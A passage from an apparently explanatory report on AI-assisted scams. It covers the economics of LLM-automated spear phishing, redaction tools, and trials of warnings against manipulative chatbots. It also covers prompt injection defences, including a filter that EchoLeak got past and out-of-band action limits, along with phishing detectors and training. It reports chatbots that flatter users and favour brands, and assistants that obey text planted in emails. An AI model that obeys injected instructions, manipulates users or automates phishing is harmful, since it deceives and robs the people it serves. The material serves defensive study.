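| Kind of email | Working time per recipient | Profit per hour at the US wage ($34.55) | Profit per hour at the global wage ($2.25) |
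|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted spam | 15 minutes | −$33.10 | −$0.80 |
| Human expert | 30 minutes | −$31.10 | $1.20 |
| Automated | 1 minute | $65.70 | $98.00 |
| Automated with human help | 4 minutes 24 seconds | $7.40 | $39.70 |

Automation is the most profitable method at all three rates, but at the lowest rate and the US wage it earns less than an ordinary job.

The working times make manual phishing look much less profitable than it is. The model includes 30 minutes of work for every recipient of the human expert's email, although all 24 received the same message. If each half-hour of writing covered 24 people, the human expert would earn about $48 an hour above the US wage, not far below the figure for the automated emails. The expert's email would need several versions for a more varied audience, but the adapted spam would not. Spammers send the same text to millions of people, yet the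 model includes 15 minutes of work for each recipient.

The model also leaves out the time it takes to turn a click into money, and Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that this makes their profit estimates too high. At the middle rate, an hour of automated phishing produces about 0.76 victims. If emptying each victim's account and moving the money took two hours, the profit at the US wage would fall from $65.70 to about $5 an hour.

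### How many targets automation needs

The hourly profits also exclude the cost of building the software, which Heiding and colleagues put at 260 hours of an engineer's time, or $16,120. At the global wage, the phisher would recover that cost after 2,832 targets at the highest rate, 9,878 at the middle rate and 45,860 at the lowest. These numbers may have fallen, since coding assistants can now do much of the programming.

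The paper's figures do not support its claim that, with around 5,000 targets, automated phishing is more profitable than a human expert at all three rates. At the middle rate, the software would not yet have paid for itself after 5,000 targets, while the human expert would have made a small profit. By these figures, automation becomes more profitable than the expert at roughly 16,000 targets. An earlier version of the paper used a Russian wage of $5.47 an hour, which puts the crossover at about 6,200 targets, and the claim about 5,000 seems not to have been updated when the wage changed.

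However, a human expert who spent half an hour on each of 16,000 people would need 8,000 hours, or about four years of full-time work. The automated system would need about 270 hours, plus the time to build it. For someone who wants to send that many individual emails, saving time may matter more than saving on wages.

### Where "fifty times" comes from

Other pages repeat the fiftyfold increase in profit that Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* mentions. Microsoft's *New cyberthreats such as AI-enhanced phishing can boost the profitability of attacks* (2025) gives the figure in its headline, and SC Media's *Higher phishing success, profitability seen with AI emails* takes it from The Register's coverage of the report.

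Microsoft took the figure from the earlier version of the paper, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024), which does not show the calculation. The figure most likely comes from that version's table of hourly profits. At the highest rate and the Russian wage, the human expert makes $6.10 an hour and the automated emails make $338.60, about 55 times as much. In every other case in the table, manual phishing earns less than an ordinary job, so a ratio would be meaningless.

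The 2026 paper still gives the ratio as 50, but with its lower wage the ratio is about 36 at the highest rate and 82 at the middle one. The ratio varies this much because the human expert's profit is close to zero, so a small change in that profit changes the ratio a lot.

The fifty-fold figure also compares profits per hour, which matters to an attacker with an unlimited supply of targets. When both methods use the same list of targets, automation raises profits by only about a fifth. At the highest rate and the global wage, the automated emails earn about $5.69 per recipient and the human expert's emails earn $4.69, before the cost of building the software.

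### Why some scammers may want to look crude

Some scammers still send implausible emails about a foreign fortune, even though fluent text is cheap. *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?* (2012), by the Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley, argues that the implausible story saves them time. Sending the first email costs almost nothing, but a scammer then has to spend time on everyone who replies. A crude story puts off sceptical people, who would waste the scammer's time and never pay, so most of the replies come from the most gullible.

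A model that handles the replies could undermine this strategy. In an invented example, a crude email gets 100 replies and 10 people pay $1,000 each. A convincing one gets 1,000 replies and 20 people pay the same amount.

| Cost of handling each reply | Profit from the crude email | Profit from the convincing email |
|---|---|---|
| $20 (a person) | $8,000 | $0 |
| $0.50 (a model) | $9,950 | $19,500 |

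In this example, the convincing email becomes the better choice once handling a reply costs less than about $11. A cheap model therefore removes the reason Herley gives for writing crude emails, provided that it persuades people about as well as the scammer would.

Scammers have other reasons to avoid sceptical people, though. Sceptical people may report the scammer's email or bank account, and a model that talks to ten times as many people gives ten times as many the chance to do so. A person may also have to take over from the model when the victim wants a phone call or is about to pay. No trial described here has compared crude scams with convincing ones when a model answers the replies. The better English in recent spam fits the prediction, but spammers may have improved their English only to get past filters.

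Herley's argument also does not apply to every fraud. A fake login page collects passwords without a conversation, so its owner has little reason to deter sceptical visitors.

### The same sums for web pages

For planted pages and mass-produced websites, a place in search results or in a chatbot's answer corresponds to delivery, and visits correspond to clicks. If a page costs three cents to write and earns one cent in advertising per visit, three visits pay for the text. If a person spent an hour writing it at $30 an hour, the page would need 3,000 visits. Using a model therefore makes pages profitable even on subjects that hardly anyone searches for, as long as the site's other costs are small.

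Someone who plants a false claim needs people to ask about it. Liu and colleagues got a made-up research topic into a chatbot's answers for $14, but nobody was likely to ask about it or buy anything because of it. Popular questions are worth more but harder to influence. The false customer-support numbers described earlier could be unusually profitable because demand for such numbers can be high and competition low.

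Cheap text alone does not make pages rank well in search results, so some owners of mass-produced pages also pay for an old domain. If a search engine then removes the site from its results, the owner loses the search traffic to every page, and replacing the domain may cost far more than rewriting the text.

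## Trials of defences: filters, training, warnings and limits on access

A defence can stop an attack at any step, from reaching the victim to collecting the money. The earliest defences can act before any attack, when a user is about to give a chatbot information it does not need.

### Catching personal details before they leave

*Rescriber* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a browser extension that highlights personal details in a message to ChatGPT before the user sends it. The user can replace a name with a placeholder, or a street address with a vaguer phrase such as "near Central Park". When ChatGPT replies, the extension puts the original details back on the user's screen. In a test with 12 people, it reduced unnecessary disclosure in every prompt they tried. One version used GPT-4o to find the details, and another used Llama 3 8B, which can run on a home computer. The GPT-4o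 version caught more, but people liked the two about equally, perhaps because users cannot easily tell what a tool has missed.

Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, watched ten computer science students summarise documents and draft emails in an imitation of ChatGPT. In the first session, the students concentrated on the tasks and showed little concern for privacy. In the second, a panel held back any message containing names, addresses or similar details and offered to disguise those details. The students then protected more of this information, sometimes by editing messages themselves. The panel also displayed ChatGPT's setting for opting out of training, and the students used it more. Everyone worked first without the panel and then with it, so practice may explain part of the change.

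*Disclose with Care* (Li, Xiao and Li, 2026) describes a larger, randomised trial in which a chatbot interviewed 188 people about using AI in job interviews. Afterwards, one group could edit their answers freely, another could also see AI suggestions for hiding personal details, and a control group could not edit.

| Group | People | Personal details per message at the end | Change through editing |
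|---|---|---|---|
| No editing | 66 | 0.247 | None |
| Free editing | 62 | 0.259 | 2.6% more |
| Editing with AI suggestions | 60 | 0.107 | 41.2% fewer |

The suggestions helped without making the answers noticeably less relevant or clear. Free editing didn't help, because people mostly used it to correct typos, change answers or add explanations. The final transcripts of the group with suggestions contained 57 per cent fewer details per message than the control group's. Editing accounts for only part of this difference, so the group with suggestions had probably disclosed less to begin with.

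People who had disclosed the most details removed the smallest share of them. The top quarter started with an average of 13.3 details and removed 36 per cent, while the bottom quarter started with 3.5 and removed 62 per cent. The participants edited their messages after the interview, when OpenAI, whose models ran it, had already received the originals. They also had nothing else to do at that point, whereas someone waiting for help with a debt may be more inclined to dismiss a warning.

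### What redaction misses

These tools depend on their detectors. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a free model that runs on the user's computer. In a standard test it found 98 per cent of the personal details, and 94 per cent of its flags were correct. But it looks for only eight kinds of data, such as names, phone numbers, account numbers and passwords. It doesn't look for health, religion or income, so a question about an embarrassing symptom would pass through unchanged.

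A message can also reveal facts that it does not state. Wang and Feamster (2026), in *Beyond PII*, showed short texts to 240 Americans and asked what a language model could infer about the writers. Participants did only slightly better than chance. When they tried to rewrite a text to block an inference while keeping its meaning, they usually failed. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) argues that removing particular words gives users a false sense of safety, because the rest of the message may still reveal what they wanted to hide.

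### What redaction costs

Removing sensitive details from a prompt can make a chatbot's answer worse, by an amount that depends on the question. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions*, removed sensitive statements from 384 prompts and had a model score the answers. When the user wanted a practical task done, removing health details made almost no difference, but removing details about the people involved lowered the score sharply. Replacing health details with invented ones was far worse than leaving them out, because the chatbot based its answer on the false details.

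The researchers then trained a small model to decide what to keep, remove or replace. In its cautious mode, 40.5 per cent of the sensitive statements still got through. In the mode that favours usefulness, the answers were at least as good as the originals in 86.8 per cent of cases, but the model left unchanged 62.8 per cent of the details it had found. The language model that judged these answers had also generated the small model's training examples, so its judgements may have been biased in the small model's favour.

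Invented details performed much better in other studies. *SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) replaced personal details with realistic substitutes and restored the originals in the reply. This scored 94.85 per cent for similarity of meaning, against 81.59 per cent for placeholders. *Say Something Else* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) had chatbots draft messages for users with something to hide, such as an employee who needs time off for a job interview elsewhere. Leaving out the real reason preserved 86.6 per cent of the message's usefulness, and inventing another preserved 98.5 per cent.

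These results are compatible with those on health, because a false name seldom affects a chatbot's advice but a false illness does. *CAPID* (2026) therefore proposes masking only the details that a question does not need. The drafting study also concerns a different kind of privacy, since the invented reason hides the truth from the employer but not from the chatbot's provider. It also requires the chatbot to lie for the user.

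### Warnings about the chatbot itself

Redaction does not protect users from a chatbot's manipulative advice. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) tested a separate program that watches the conversation and warns the user. In the trial, 150 people planned a trip and prepared a work presentation with a chatbot that flattered them, favoured certain brands or slipped in things they had not asked for.

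People followed 71.7 per cent of the manipulative recommendations without warnings and 53.7 per cent with brief warnings during the chat. Neither teaching people about the tricks beforehand nor showing warnings that required a written response significantly reduced how often people followed the recommendations. However, each group had about 30 people, so the trial could have missed a moderate benefit.

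Few people noticed the manipulation even with help. Participants could flag suspicious replies, but 80 per cent never flagged a manipulative one. The warnings seem to have made people more cautious without helping them recognise the manipulation. The trial did not test requests for personal data, so we do not know whether such warnings would work against the malicious chatbots described earlier.

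### Filtering text and training models

A warning is less useful against prompt injection, because the user may never see the text that contains it. Developers can instead use a filter, a separate program that checks each email or web page before it enters the model's context. The filter is often a small language model trained on examples of harmless and malicious text. Microsoft's classifier for Copilot, which EchoLeak got past, was such a filter. A filter also has to let through harmless text that contains instructions, such as a recipe or a software manual. Filters do worse when attackers adapt to them, as *AutoDojo* (2026) found in a test of ten defences of various kinds.

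Developers also train the model to rank instructions by their source. They give it many examples of conflicting instructions, such as a request to summarise a document that contains a command to do something else. The training rewards the model for writing the summary and penalises it for obeying the command in the document. This makes the model more likely to ignore such commands but does not guarantee that it will.

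*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports over 20,000 automated attacks on nine combinations of defences. Each attack was an attempt to make a model reveal secrets the researchers had given it. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each with its default safety settings, revealed every secret. The attacking system could keep trying for hundreds of rounds and learn from each reply, which someone who plants text in a single email usually cannot do. These failures therefore do not measure how often one malicious email would succeed.

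The only defence that worked was ordinary program code that checked each reply for the secrets before delivering it. No secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks. This method works well when the operator knows exactly what must be kept secret, such as a password, but it is much harder to write a program that recognises any private information in somebody's inbox.

### Limits that work even when the attack fools the model

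Limits on an assistant's access can work even if the attack goes undetected. Once an assistant has read an email from a stranger, for example, the software around the model can stop it from loading outside images, visiting unfamiliar addresses or writing to anyone the user has not named. If the email contains a prompt injection, the model may follow it and issue a request to send the inbox to the attacker. The software blocks the request however the email is worded, because its rule restricts the assistant's actions. This removes the channel for sending data out, one of Willison's three conditions for data theft.

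Willison has also proposed splitting the work between two models. One reads only the user's request and decides which tools to use. The other reads the untrusted text but has no tools. The software passes the second model's output to its destination without showing it to the first. A malicious email could then falsify a summary, but it could not make the assistant open another file or send a message.

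The few results so far are encouraging. In an early, small test, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) found that attacks on an assistant with limits enforced outside the model succeeded 4.2 per cent of the time, and 2.6 per cent when they were adapted to the defence. The difference is too small to mean much, but adapting the attacks clearly did not bring the large gains it brings against other defences. *AutoDojo* also found that some defences of this kind gave real protection.

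Attacks in that benchmark succeeded considerably more often when the user's request was vague. A plausible reason is that "tell Anna I can come on Friday" requires permission to write to only one person, while "deal with my overnight emails" could cover almost any action.

The limits make an assistant less useful. If it cannot send anything after reading a stranger's email, it cannot answer that email by itself. It can ask the user to approve each step, but people who approve dozens of harmless steps a day may stop reading them. Limits on actions also don't keep false information out of an answer, so the landlord's listing from the opening section could still get an undeserved recommendation. And developers have to build the limits correctly, which Microsoft had not done with Copilot's list of approved addresses.

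### Language models as phishing detectors

A mail filter is the first defence against phishing, but the university's filter in Braunschweig flagged only one of the researchers' 3,949 emails. A language model can also assess what an email is meant to make its reader do. Heiding, Schneier and colleagues tested four models on this in their 2024 paper. The models were often slightly less accurate than people, though they sometimes recognised malicious emails that people had missed. In the later study by Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected well over 90 per cent of phishing emails with few false alarms.

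Even a low rate of false alarms matters, because most emails people receive are honest. In an invented example, 20 of 10,000 emails are phishing, and a detector catches 95 per cent of them but wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest emails. It flags 19 phishing emails and about 100 honest ones, so about five out of six flags are mistakes. In a test with equal numbers of honest and phishing emails, almost all of the same detector's flags would be correct. A company might therefore use the detector to add warnings to suspicious emails rather than delete them. An attacker can also put text in an email to manipulate the detector, which is a form of prompt injection.

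### Training staff to spot phishing

Many employers send staff imitation phishing emails and show a short lesson to anyone who clicks. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports the most thorough test of this practice. Over eight months in 2023, UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system, sent 19,789 employees one such email a month, using ten different emails in all. It randomly assigned the employees to one of four kinds of lesson or to a control group that saw only an error page after clicking.

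Averaged across the ten emails, about 12 per cent of trained staff clicked, compared with about 14 per cent of the untrained control group, a difference of 1.7 percentage points. The difference is statistically significant, but which email people received mattered far more, as four of the ten show.

| Subject of the email | Clicked in the control group | Clicked in the four trained groups |
|---|---|---|
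| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.0 to 1.3% |
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.5 to 2.4% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4 to 20.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9 to 32.0% |

The employees also had to take a longer security course every year. Those who had just completed it clicked about as often as those who had taken it more than a year before.

The effect was small partly because few people studied the lessons. Over half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and only 24 per cent were completed. Staff who had completed an interactive lesson were 19 per cent less likely to click later than others who had been offered one. But people who choose to finish a lesson may be more careful anyway, so this does not show that making everyone finish would help.

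Earlier studies found larger benefits. In laboratory experiments, volunteers got better at spotting phishing emails after a lesson. But in one experiment they spent 15 minutes on the training, far longer than the hospital staff did. Some workplace studies also found that clicks fell over time, but they had no untrained group for comparison. If a company sends the vacation email in January and the password email in June, clicks will fall even if nobody has learned anything. A study of a company with 19,000 employees tried to correct for such differences statistically and still found a benefit, so the question is not completely settled.

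Other controlled trials support the more pessimistic view. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) followed about 14,000 employees for 15 months and found that 801 people with training fell for two or more emails, compared with 647 people without it. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain and Jost, 2024) found that training helped a little by regularly reminding employees that phishing exists, but they rarely read the content. If so, a company could get much the same benefit from a short reminder and save staff time.

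### Protection after the click

In the hospital trial, 56 per cent of the staff clicked a phishing link at least once in eight months. An employer therefore has to assume that some people will be fooled by a fake login page. A password doesn't protect them, because they type it into the page. A one-time code sent by text message is only slightly better, since the criminal can copy it from the fake page to the real one within seconds.

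When a user registers a passkey or physical security key with a website, their device creates a pair of linked cryptographic keys for that site's address. The website gets the public key, and the private key stays under the control of the user's device or password manager. When the user logs in, the website sends a random number. The device uses the private key to sign that number together with the page's address, which the browser supplies.

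A fake page has the wrong address, so the device finds no matching key and signs nothing. The criminal cannot get around this by passing on a random number from the real website, because the browser still reports the fake address. Even a user who is completely convinced by the email and the page has no password or code to give away.

Passkeys protect only the login. They do not stop a bookkeeper from paying a false invoice, or malware from taking over a computer where the user has already logged in. They also do not stop the device-code attacks described earlier, because those use the genuine login page. If a website still accepts a password when someone claims to have lost their passkey, attackers can still phish for that password.

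### What the law requires of operators

The law can deter operators from misusing data that technical defences do not keep from them. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to have a legal basis for using personal data, to collect no more than they need, to explain what they do with it and to report serious breaches. The diet adviser from the opening section would break these rules by hiding why it asks about income and illness. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has also required chatbots to make clear that they are machines, unless this is obvious.

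The US Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, such as those that break promises about consumers' data. A California law in force since January 2026 requires operators of companion chatbots to disclose that the chatbot is AI if a user could be misled, and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.

In December 2024, Italy's data-protection authority announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI under the GDPR, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*. It had concluded that OpenAI trained ChatGPT on personal data without an adequate legal basis and did not properly inform people. It also accused OpenAI of failing to notify it of a March 2023 data breach.

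A court in Rome suspended the order in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. ADVANT Nctm's *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026) explains that the court ruled only on jurisdiction and never examined the alleged violations. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country of a company's main European office normally leads cross-border cases, and OpenAI's is in Ireland. The case therefore did not settle whether OpenAI had a legal basis for training ChatGPT on people's data. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the ruling as overturning the substance of the order, but it was written the day after the ruling, before the court published its reasoning.
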